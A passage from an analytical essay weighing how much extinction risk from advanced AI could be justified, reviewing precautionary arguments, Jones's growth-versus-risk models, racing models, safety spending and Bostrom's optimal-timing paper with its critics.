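That reason is outweighed if one island child in ten dies before age five and the new society would save nearly all of them, because no language is worth that many children's lives. Pugh and colleagues note that Cohen thought justice always overrides the conservative bias. But the islanders could build a clinic and keep their language. Pugh and colleagues discuss Cohen's example of All Souls College in Oxford, which has gained plumbing and electricity over the centuries and kept its character. A glass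 tower in the middle of its main quadrangle would damage that character. Cohen's principle is therefore more useful for choosing between ways of changing than for deciding whether to change at all.

The case is harder to judge if the culture disappears slowly and nobody minds. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues that we have reason to preserve things because people are attached to them and breaking an attachment is painful. If each generation of islanders cared a little less about the language, its end might hurt nobody, and this reason would fade. On Cohen's view, something would still be lost. The islanders' great-grandchildren might also love the new culture and have reason to keep it, just as English speakers today value a language that the Norman Conquest helped to create. Bader's puzzle is easier to accept here, because the people who regret the change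 are not the ones who welcome it.

Cohen's conservatism counts against a future in which AI sweeps away existing ways of life, even if it replaces them with better ones. It counts much less against AI that people can adopt piece by piece. Existing people are also valuable, and Pugh and colleagues argue that drugs to extend life would conserve what we value. Since so many people die every day, his view could even support using AI to speed up medical progress.

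### Better safe than sorry

The precautionary principle is a more practical defence of caution, and governments have written versions of it into treaties and laws. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a weak version, which says that governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage shouldn't use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is hard to object to, but it doesn't tell a government how much precaution to take.

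The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* explains that the strong form also covers damage that is neither serious nor irreversible, and that it reverses the burden of proof. A company has to show that something new is safe before introducing it, and regulators can stop it without showing that it is dangerous.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong form of the principle is "literally paralyzing". It forbids action that creates a risk, but inaction and regulation create risks too. A regulator who keeps a drug off the market until its maker proves it safe may protect some patients while others die for lack of it. If governments must avoid every risk to health, they can neither approve the drug nor refuse it. The principle would likewise rule out both building advanced AI and banning it. It seems to give clear advice only if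 we forget the dangers of doing nothing, as a person with status quo bias would.

*Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends the strong form as a way of making companies research the risks of what they sell. This is a good answer to the charge of paralysis, because a rule that companies must provide evidence before selling a new chemical doesn't forbid doing nothing. But the rule avoids the contradiction by examining only the dangers of new chemicals and ignoring those of old ones. Regulators who use it need some other way to count the people whom a new product would have saved.

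### Only for catastrophes

Sunstein still supports precaution in some cases. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes two narrower principles. Under the first, regulators who don't know the size and likelihood of an irreversible harm should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. Under the second, they should take special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible.

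*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gives three grounds for the second of these. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits long after they have left office. And sometimes nobody can put a reliable probability on the worst case, so ordinary expected-value calculations aren't much help.

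All three apply to superintelligence. But the narrower principles have problems too. Sunstein points out in *Irreversibility* (2010) that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. A death from cancer while the world waits for a cure is permanent. If every permanent loss calls for special precautions, we are back to a principle that forbids both building AI and waiting.

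Sunstein distinguishes losses that are irreversible because they take away our flexibility to respond to what we learn later from losses that are irreversible because what we lose is unique. Every person is unique, so in the second sense both sides can claim to be preventing irreversible harm. The first sense distinguishes their claims better. A death from cancer is a tragedy, but everyone else can still change policy next year. Extinction, or a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow, would end that freedom for everyone. Delay could also end it if a temporary ban became permanent, though later generations would have at least some chance of lifting the ban.

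It is also hard to decide which catastrophes to take seriously, since someone can invent a story in which almost any technology ends the world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists how plausible a threat must be among the questions that any version of the principle has to answer. One reasonable standard may be whether the threat has a mechanism that experts can examine. Teller's worry about igniting the atmosphere rested on a physical mechanism, so Oppenheimer was right to have other physicists check it before the test. A worry with no mechanism wouldn't have deserved the same effort.

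### Who has to prove what

The reversal test does not justify a general presumption in favour of change. If the present is rarely the best we could do, some change would improve it, but we still don't know which. No car engine is perfect, yet most random alterations to one would make it worse. Advanced AI would alter wages, medicine and government all at once, and the fact that each could be better is little reason to expect the combined result to be better.

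A general presumption against change does no better. It would have blocked the first smallpox vaccine, because Edward Jenner couldn't have proved in advance that it was safe. It also rests on the false assumption that we can keep the status quo.

The burden of proof should depend on the kind of change being proposed. A hospital that wants to try an AI tool for reading X-rays can test it on a few wards, compare its results with those of the hospital's doctors, and stop if patients do worse. Critics of that trial should have to point to a specific danger. Nobody can test a superintelligence on one town and be sure that the effects will stay there. Its worst outcomes would be catastrophic, and people might have no chance to correct a mistake. Its developers should therefore have to show beforehand that those outcomes are unlikely enough, given what is at stake. They are also in the best position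 to supply the evidence, because they would know far more about the system than anyone else.

People who want to go ahead with advanced AI shouldn't have to prove that it carries no risk, because nobody could prove that about waiting either. People who want to wait also have a burden of proof. They should say what they expect researchers to learn in the meantime, say what evidence would persuade them to go ahead, and count the people who will die during the delay.

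If neither side can meet its burden of proof, waiting is the better default as long as it keeps both choices open. That would change if waiting became more dangerous than going ahead. If there were good evidence that an engineered pandemic would probably kill most people within ten years, and that only a superintelligence could prevent it, the burden of proof would fall on the people who wanted to wait.

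## How much risk of extinction could economic growth justify?

Developers can't show that the risk of a catastrophe is low enough until someone says how low it has to be. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024; working paper 2023) offers two models for working this out when the gain is economic growth and the danger is extinction. Both are simple enough to check with a calculator.

### When to switch the AI off

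In the first model, people choose how many years, *T*, to use a powerful AI. Consumption grows at a rate *g* while the AI is on, but each year also carries a chance *δ* that it kills everyone. If each person consumes *c*₀ at the start, then after *T* years

consumption per person, *c* = *c*₀*e*^(*gT*)

chance that humanity survives = *e*^(−*δT*)

Jones simplifies by assuming that all the growth and danger arrive at once, that survivors then consume the same amount every year forever, and that being dead has a utility of zero. The best *T* maximizes expected utility, *e*^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*). Population size and the weight given to future years would multiply the whole expression, so they don't change the best *T*.

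Suppose people leave the AI on a little longer. They lose a fraction *δ* of *u*(*c*), because they might all die. They gain *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the utility of one extra dollar of consumption. They should stop when the loss equals the gain, which happens when

*u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*) = *g*/*δ*

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones starts from a typical American figure of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 for each of those years. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

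This value rises as people get richer. A rich person has more to enjoy in a year and benefits less from an extra dollar, so they would give up more dollars for a year of life. How fast the value rises depends on relative risk aversion, γ. If *c* is a person's consumption as a multiple of today's American average, the value of a year of life is 6 + log *c* when γ is 1, and 7*c* − 1 when γ is 2. Doubling consumption from today's average raises the value from 6 to 6.7 when γ is 1, and to 13 when γ is 2.

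Suppose the AI produces growth of 10% a year and *δ* is 1%. Then *g*/*δ* is 10, and people should leave the AI on until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. With γ = 1, log *c* has to rise by 4, so consumption has to grow 55-fold. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − *e*^(−0.4), or one in three. With γ = 2, 7*c* − 1 reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher. People should then switch the AI off after four and a half years, when the cumulative risk is about 4%.

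If *δ* is 2%, *g*/*δ* is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should stop at once, even with γ = 1. Raising the yearly risk from 1% to 2% therefore changes the answer from 40 years to none. Jones admits that both values are "completely made up", and nobody can measure the danger precisely enough to choose between them.

The model also implies that rich and poor people should disagree about how long to keep the AI on, even though one decision has to cover both. With γ = 2 and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, someone who consumes twice the American average should want it off immediately. Someone who consumes half the average should want it on for about 11 years, at a total extinction risk of 11%.

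### A single gamble

The second model is closer to the choice over superintelligence, because people either adopt the AI permanently or never do. Adopting it carries a one-off chance of killing everyone. Without it, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. The risk cutoff is

1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI if humanity survives)

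Jones calculates how much extinction risk would be justified by growth of 10% a year, and how much by an AI that makes consumption infinite immediately. He does each calculation twice, first assuming that AI does not change the death rate and then assuming that it halves it.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
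| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The first row stands in for logarithmic utility. If γ is 1 or lower, the cutoff for infinite consumption is 100%, so any chance of survival would justify the risk. Jones finds this unappealing, as most people presumably would.

When γ is 2, even infinite wealth justifies a risk of only 7%, because utility is 7 − 1/*c*, which can never exceed 7, and life today already scores 6. Ordinary growth would also close much of that gap eventually. When all future years are added up with the model's discounting, a person's future is worth 325 without AI, 342 with 10% growth and 350 with infinite consumption. A risk of extinction of about 7% is enough to cancel the gain from 325 to 350.

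Longer life is different because it gives people more years at a score of 6 or 7, and the extra years don't lose value as they accumulate. Halving the death rate raises the total to 458 with fast growth. Even if the AI did nothing for growth, the total would be 438, which would justify a risk of about 26%. So for anyone whose γ is 2 or more, the case for taking a large risk depends mostly on medicine, and economic growth adds little.

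The cutoff therefore depends heavily on what would happen without the powerful AI. If ordinary research and narrower AI would cut the death rate to 0.75% anyway, half the reduction that the powerful AI would achieve, the cutoff for γ = 2 falls from 29% to about 18%. The model also assumes that the AI delivers its health benefits immediately, although clinical trials take years.

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the highest acceptable risk of extinction. When Jones lowers the discount rate, this cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1% for infinite consumption with γ = 2, because there is more future to lose. But if the AI also halves deaths, lowering the discount rate raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%. The 91% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the birth rate stays fixed, so that fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In another of Jones's examples, where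 the number of births each year is constant and people live twice as long, the cutoff is lower but still very high, at 50%.

### What the numbers depend on

Growiec and Prettner (2025) use a similar model in *The Economics of p(doom)* and reach a much more cautious answer. With γ = 1.5, a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30% a year after AI takes over, they find that people should accept at most a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction. With γ = 2, the limit is about 0.001%.

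Most of the difference comes from the value placed on life. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life is barely worth living, which would be around a dollar a year for an average American. With γ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's calculation. Using Jones's figure instead raises the cutoff from 0.28% to about 16%. Jones's figure is easier to defend because it comes from how Americans trade money against small risks of death. But nobody knows whether people would make the same trade when the whole species is at stake.

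The ceiling on utility matters just as much. Tom Houlden (2024), in a post also called "The AI Dilemma", reports Trammell's objection that the ceiling may rise as people invent new things. A king in the year 1000 couldn't have bought antibiotics at any price. If AI immediately raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, and nothing else would raise it, the cutoff for γ = 2 and 10% growth would rise from 4.9% to 17%.

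The cutoff depends less on the growth rate than one might expect. If AI raised growth to 4% a year instead of 10%, the cutoff would be 2.5%. This lower cutoff is still a reason for caution if weak links delay the gains from AI, as Jones expects.

Jones also errs in the other direction by assuming that humanity faces no risk of extinction without AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner object to models of this kind because some risky technologies already exist. If the world faces a background risk of 0.1% a year and AI would end it, the cutoff with γ = 2 and 10% growth roughly doubles to 9.6%. Removing the background risk lowers mortality, as curing a disease does, so it counts for far more than extra consumption.

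### Gains for some, risk for everyone

In both models a single planner decides for everybody, and everybody gets the same consumption. If people instead start out equal but only one in ten benefits from the faster growth, the cutoff with γ = 2 falls from 4.9% to 0.5%. If the same tenth are also the only ones who live longer, the cutoff with both benefits falls from 29% to about 4%. The other nine-tenths would risk their lives and gain nothing. Sharing the gains widely would therefore make a larger risk easier to justify, as well as making the outcome fairer.

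There is also no planner to make this decision. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies to make it, and they think the public record of such people suggests an unusually low aversion to existential risk. Competition could also make them feel forced to take the gamble.

*Strategic Preemption* gives a simple way to see what competition does. In the two-player model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a planner should deploy AI only if its value is at least

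(*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

where *I* is the investment needed, *π* is the chance that deployment is safe and *D* is what each player loses in a catastrophe. If *I* is 10, *D* is 100 and *π* is 90%, the planner waits for a value of 33. A developer who ignored the other player's loss would go ahead at 22. With eight billion people bearing the loss instead of two, the difference would be far greater.

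Even if Jones's cutoff were exactly right, companies could take risks well beyond it. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a certain market size, the firms race towards artificial general intelligence (roughly, advanced AI) even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. Splitting the same resources among more firms also shifts effort from safety to speed.

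### Is extinction just a lot of deaths?

Jones treats a 10% chance of human extinction as equivalent to the death of 10% of the population, since each person has the same chance of dying in both cases. But if 800 million people died, the survivors could rebuild and have children, whereas after an extinction nobody could. Many people think this makes extinction much worse, and Jones accepts that this view could lower the cutoffs.

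Growiec and Prettner suggest an evolutionary reason for the same intuition. A population can replace individuals who die by reproducing, but it can't recover from a disaster that kills everyone at once. We should therefore expect humanity to tolerate less risk of extinction than individuals tolerate of their own deaths.

The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, tried to build such caution into the mathematics. In Jones's model, twice as many people are twice as good. Harsimony instead assumes that each additional person adds less value, much as each additional dollar does. In one version, with AI raising population growth from 1% to 2%, the acceptable risk falls from about 30% in Jones's model to 8%. A milder version gives 36%, which is higher than the original. Being cautious about population therefore doesn't guarantee a lower cutoff, because the result depends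 on how the caution enters the formula.

### If AI can be made safer first

Jones's cutoffs compare adopting AI now with never adopting it. They leave out the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk. Suppose γ is 2, AI would bring 10% growth and halve the death rate, and the risk of extinction is 20%. That risk is below the cutoff of 29%, so building now is better than never building. But waiting ten years is better than building now if the wait would bring the risk below about 17%. The improvement needed is larger when the starting risk is lower. If the risk starts at 10%, a ten-year wait is better only if it cuts the risk to about 5%, because people lose more by delaying AI's benefits when they are more likely to survive to enjoy them.

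Houlden extends the first model in two ways. The first is to let the economy grow by 2% a year when the AI is off, where Jones assumed no growth. With 10% growth from AI, a yearly risk of 1% and nearly logarithmic utility, this cuts the optimal number of years to leave the AI on from 37 to 15. (The first figure is 37 rather than 40 because Houlden uses a γ of 1.01.) In another case, the 2% growth means that people who would otherwise have used the AI should never switch it on.

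The other extension is a pause for safety research. Houlden considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, when AI would bring growth of 30%. The pause raised welfare by up to 3.3% in some cases with a low γ, but in most cases it slightly reduced welfare because it delayed the growth. Houlden also looked for the best length of pause if each year cut the yearly risk by about 10%. Some of the best pauses were long, including one of 13 years that brings the yearly risk down to 0.27%. Houlden later found that the code had missed some of the best solutions. With the corrected code, pausing is best in more cases.

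These results assume that a pause produces safety at a known rate. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, starts from the fact that nobody knows how productive safety research is. In Gan's scenario, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original development path, the chance falls to 8%. Because of the delay, customers lose 13% of the value they would have got from AI services over five years, including all the value from the first two years.

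The delay is manageable because computing power keeps growing while the company waits. If it doubles every six months, a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power to follow a path that would originally have taken half, and can use the rest for safety. These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. In the same scenario, if safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan's central case assumes, no policy would let the company keep the danger below the chosen limit and finish within a year of the original date.

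### What to spend on safety

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much people should pay to make it less dangerous. The paper begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

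The baseline case assumes a 1% risk of extinction, realised after ten years, and people who care only about their own lives. Money can remove at most half of the risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones finds that people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable. It rises to 29.5% if people also care modestly about future generations.

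Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different ones, including initial risks from zero to 2%. The best level of spending to reduce the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

The baseline figure is hard to reconcile with the value of life it is based on. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000 at present incomes. It would reduce their chance of dying by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model appears to compare the benefit of ten years' spending with the cost of only one year. If it counted the cost of all ten years, the baseline case would justify no spending, and the 8.3% answer would apply to an initial risk of 5% instead of 0.5%.

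A simpler argument for spending a good deal avoids this problem. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones recommends spending at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. The United States has about 340 million people, so at $10 million a life, lowering the chance of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point is worth about $340 billion. A year of this spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by roughly that much. This seems achievable if good safety projects still lack money, though researchers might struggle to use so much at once.

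Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes. They think democratic governments should rely on this analysis rather than on arguments about the interests of all future generations, because those arguments would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now.

Governments and companies still have reasons to spend too little on safety. In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the economist and minister Andrew Leigh describes survival as a global public good, so each country can leave the cost to others. Future people would also benefit from safer AI, but they can't vote or contribute. Jones told Gilson that AI companies face a similar problem, because a company that slows down alone may do little to reduce the danger and will fall behind its rivals. One of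 Jones's suggestions is to tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research. The tax would also make racing more expensive, but companies could avoid it by moving to a country without one.

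## Should people alive today want superintelligence soon?

In Jones's calculations, longer life was the best reason to accept a large risk of extinction, and the AI only halved the death rate. In a 2026 working paper, Bostrom considers a much larger benefit, asking when people now alive should want superintelligence if it would cure ageing.

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have surgery. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette, because a roulette player who puts the gun down is safe. The patient's chance of dying on any given day is small, but it adds up, and without surgery they can expect to live only a few more months. Surgery might kill them at once or give them many healthy years. They might do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon, as long as they don't wait too long.

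### Forty years against 1,400

In the simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now or never do. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, everyone's annual risk of death falls permanently to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate, people live another 1,400 years on average.

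If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%.

The cutoff is this high because success would be worth 35 times what people already have. If success added only 20 years to the 40 they already have, perhaps because ageing turned out to be incurable, the cutoff would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the cutoff would rise to 67%.

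The 97% cutoff also depends on people caring as much about a year of life in the distant future as about next year. If they discount the future at 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years of life now and 40 expected years are worth about 18, which lowers the cutoff to 44%.

### When to stop waiting

Like Jones's cutoffs, these compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom's next model lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, *p* the current risk that a launch kills everyone, and *s* the rate at which that risk falls. Waiting one more year changes a person's expected years of life in three ways:

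- They might die during the year and miss their chance of a long life, which costs them *m*₀ × (1 − *p*)/*m*₁.
- The launch becomes safer, which gains them *s* × *p*/*m*₁.
- They get another year of ordinary life first, which gains them 1.

People should wait while the gains are larger than the loss. The two are equal when

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *s*)

so people should launch once the risk has fallen to this level. With *m*₀ = 1/40, *m*₁ = 1/1,400 and *s* = 10%, the threshold is about 19%. In the appendix, Bostrom treats a fall of 10% each year as a continuous rate of 10.5%, which makes the threshold 18.6%. A risk that starts at 20% gets there in eight months. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the risk or how fast research reduces it.

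Bostrom's table gives the best delay for many combinations, including these:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When research barely lowers the risk, people gain little by waiting. When research lowers it rapidly, they should wait for a much lower risk (3.4% if the risk halves every year), but they reach it quickly. The longest waits are for high risks that fall slowly. A commenter on Bostrom's paper rebuilt the model and found one mistake in the full table. For a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, the table gives a best delay of 14 years, but it should be about 31.

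Once waiting is an option, assuming that people would live forever rather than for 1,400 years raises the threshold only from 18.6% to 19.2%. Whether superintelligence cures ageing at all matters much more. If success added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be about 6%, and the best delay from a starting risk of 20% would be 11 years instead of eight months.

### How many people would die during a delay?

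The model makes waiting look worse than it is. Its constant annual death rate of one in 40 gives people the right life expectancy but has far too many of them dying soon. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.8% of the world's population dies each year, compared with 2.5% in the model. Over a ten-year delay, about 620 million people would die at the actual rate, compared with 1.8 billion at the model's rate.

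The difference arises because real people mostly die when they are old, and most people alive today aren't old. With a death rate of 0.8%, the threshold falls from 18.6% to about 6%, and the best delay for a starting risk of 20% rises from eight months to roughly ten years. So even someone who cares only about the lifespans of people now alive and expects superintelligence to cure ageing could reasonably support a long delay.

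### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom adds three complications to the basic model. The table shows the best delay when the risk falls by 10% a year, and each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| Version of the model | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| People discount the future at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
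| Life after success is twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| People are averse to risking their lives | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting alone favours waiting, because the extra centuries of life count for less and the danger is close. If life after the launch would be much better, discounting can instead favour launching earlier, since impatient people want the better life sooner. But with 3% discounting and risk falling by 10% a year, even an infinitely good life wouldn't justify an immediate launch at a risk above 34%, because waiting would improve people's chance of getting that life.

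These versions keep the exaggerated death rate. With the real death rate, the best delay in the third row would be about two years for a starting risk of 20%. Much of the hurry in that version therefore comes from impatience for a better life, not from the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom emphasises.

The last row uses a measure of risk aversion from health economics research on how people value extra years of life. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. But someone with the risk aversion used here would accept the flip if winning gave them slightly more than two and a half times their remaining lifespan. A person with 40 years left would accept a 50% chance of immediate death for a 50% chance of about 102 more years. Anyone who finds that reckless should want a longer delay than the table gives.

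### The old, the sick and the poor

People of different ages should want different launch dates. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that superintelligence would give everyone, so *m*₀ equals *m*₁ and the threshold is zero. Until they start to age, waiting another year lengthens their expected life whatever the risk. At 85, when roughly one person in ten dies each year, the threshold is 48% if the risk is falling by 10% a year.

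People who are poor, ill or unhappy also have less to lose and more to gain. Many philosophers think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off, and Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because many of the people it gives most weight to cannot wait long.

Whether giving extra weight to the worse off favours hurrying depends on who counts as worse off. If it is people with few years left, the old get extra weight, which favours hurrying, but if it is people who have lived the fewest years so far, the young get it, which favours waiting. Bostrom rejects the second view with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. It seems wrong that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it merely because they have lived for less time.

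Another view is that about seventy years make a full life, and that living much longer adds little. This would favour a much longer delay, because a launch could kill young people before they reach seventy, while the old have already lived that long. Bostrom replies that long life seems unappealing today because old age brings illness, pain and loneliness, which rejuvenation would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

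That is a good answer to the idea that seventy years are enough. The argument from poverty is weaker, because concern for the worst off is at least as good a reason to pay for clinics and vaccines in poor countries now. The wrong people may also make the decision. The forum post *nick bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence* points out that Western politicians tend to be old, which gives them an extra incentive to rush.

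### Hurry first, then pause

Bostrom summarises his practical conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligent work, then pause briefly before using it widely.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists. Before then, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which results will carry over. Afterwards, they can test the real one and use its abilities to speed up their work. In his scenarios, the risk falls by 5% or 10% a year before the system exists. Once it exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, then 25% for the next year, and then more slowly. Over those first 16 months, the risk falls by almost half.

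Suppose the system is five years away, a launch today would carry a 20% risk, and research currently lowers the risk by 5% a year. At the normal pace, developers should finish the system and then pause for about nine months, launching at a risk of 9.4%. If they could build it immediately, they should do so and pause for 16 months, launching at a risk of 10.5%. They would accept slightly more risk to get the benefits four and a half years earlier.

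This conclusion depends on assumed rates of progress. Researchers will plausibly learn more from the real system than from its predecessors, but nobody knows whether they will learn enough in 16 months to halve the risk. Bostrom's plan also assumes that developers will pause, which they would find much harder than hurrying. If they hurried and competition then forced them to launch at once, the risk would be 20%, compared with 15.5% if they had taken the five years and then launched without pausing. Bostrom acknowledges that it is unclear which developer is ahead and that any lead is only a few months.

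In another version, Bostrom makes the launch date depend on test results. People launch sooner if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. He assumes the tests are weak. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes each test four times out of five, so the tests mostly identify systems that are obviously very dangerous. Even good tests would help only if the people in charge were willing to delay when a system failed.

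Progress in ordinary medicine would also change the best date to launch superintelligence. Bostrom writes that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch. A commenter on Bostrom's paper complains that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. This is a serious gap, because narrower AI might help produce one, and people could then get much of the benefit of superintelligence without the risk of launching it.

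### How a pause could go wrong

A real pause would be messier than a delay in a model. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which one could backfire, including these:

- People pause too early, decide that it was pointless, and refuse to pause later when it would help.
- Regulators create paperwork that slows useful products and does nothing about the real dangers.
- Development continues in secret or in less cooperative countries. If the law exempts national security, it moves into the military.
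- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI advances explosively when the pause ends.
- Governments build a powerful system of control to enforce the pause, and the world becomes more totalitarian.
- A short pause never ends. Leaders keep deciding "not today", like a swimmer who can't face the cold water.

Campaigning for a pause could do harm even if the pause never happened. If people ignored the warnings and no disaster followed, they would be less likely to listen next time. Some campaigners might become violent, and AI companies might unite against their critics and give their safety researchers less influence.

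Bostrom worries least about a pause by a company that uses its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. A strictly enforced worldwide ban would prevent countries from racing ahead, but it carries the greatest danger of becoming permanent.

A commenter on Bostrom's paper objects that many items on the list describe failed pauses. For example, a successful ban would also cover research on algorithms, so there would be no sudden leap afterwards. The commenter also thinks that countries are already competing over AI, so advocates of a pause aren't to blame for that. These are fair points, but anyone proposing a pause still has to consider the chance that it will fail. The larger problem is that the list gives no probabilities and has no matching list of ways hurrying could backfire.

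Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". The mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes such caveats in *Full speed ahead!*. He calls the passage in which Bostrom limits the paper to existing people a "deniability clause", arguing that it lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions while readers act on them. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, also expects people to quote the slogan and the surgery comparison and forget the assumptions. Bostrom replied that this was plausible. He added that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it could be part of a more complicated ethics and is worth studying separately.

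That is a reasonable way to do philosophy. But critics are right to object that Bostrom concludes surgery is "the appropriate analogy" without adding that it is appropriate only if future generations don't count.

### Killing most people so that a few can live for centuries

Bostrom mentions in a footnote that the risk in his models could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A commenter on his paper illustrated what this implies with a launch that would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years each. Average remaining life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, so the simple model would count this as an improvement, though almost everyone would consider it monstrous.

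Bostrom replied that his model shows only that life expectancy rises at risks up to 97%, and that he never meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. The model leaves out fairness and the declining value of extra years, though his later models include some of these factors. He also thinks that killing people differs morally from allowing a technology to develop, even if the expected numbers are the same. In the commenter's version, some people live for centuries while others die, which matters to anyone who cares about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

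The reply successfully defends the simple model, but the commenter's point also applies to the model with waiting. In that model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, people should launch when it reaches 32%. By the same standard, launching then is equivalent to killing about a third of humanity to give the rest much longer lives. Anyone who would refuse to do that needs to explain why a one-in-three chance of killing everybody is better. For people who want humanity to continue, that chance is worse, because nobody would be left to rebuild if everybody died.

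### Wanting more than a long life

Häggström also objects that the models are based on people's well-being and mostly leave out what they want. He suspects that most people would reject even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in order to live to 1,000. A survey might prove him wrong. But if he is right, a planner who launched at a 20% risk would be overruling the people the launch was meant to help.

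Parents might give up their own chance of a very long life to protect their children. Bostrom thinks such concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because old people may want superintelligence launched later for their grandchildren's sake, while young people may want it launched earlier for their parents and grandparents.

The wish for humanity to continue has no such counterpart, since hardly anyone wants it to end. A commenter on Bostrom's paper calculated what would happen if people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. They could still expect to live about 1,000 more years, and the risk at launch would fall from 18.6% to about 6%. So even a modest concern for the future leads to a much more cautious policy. (Someone who cared only about humanity's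 survival could apply the same rule using the yearly risk of extinction in place of the death rate.)

Other commenters doubt that people care this much. One points to falling birth rates and to a survey in which people, when asked directly, didn't find extinction uniquely bad. But people can have small families and still be horrified that theirs might be the last generation. And they would want the longer delay even if they cared only enough to give up about 110 of 1,120 expected years.

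### If the cure doesn't reach everyone

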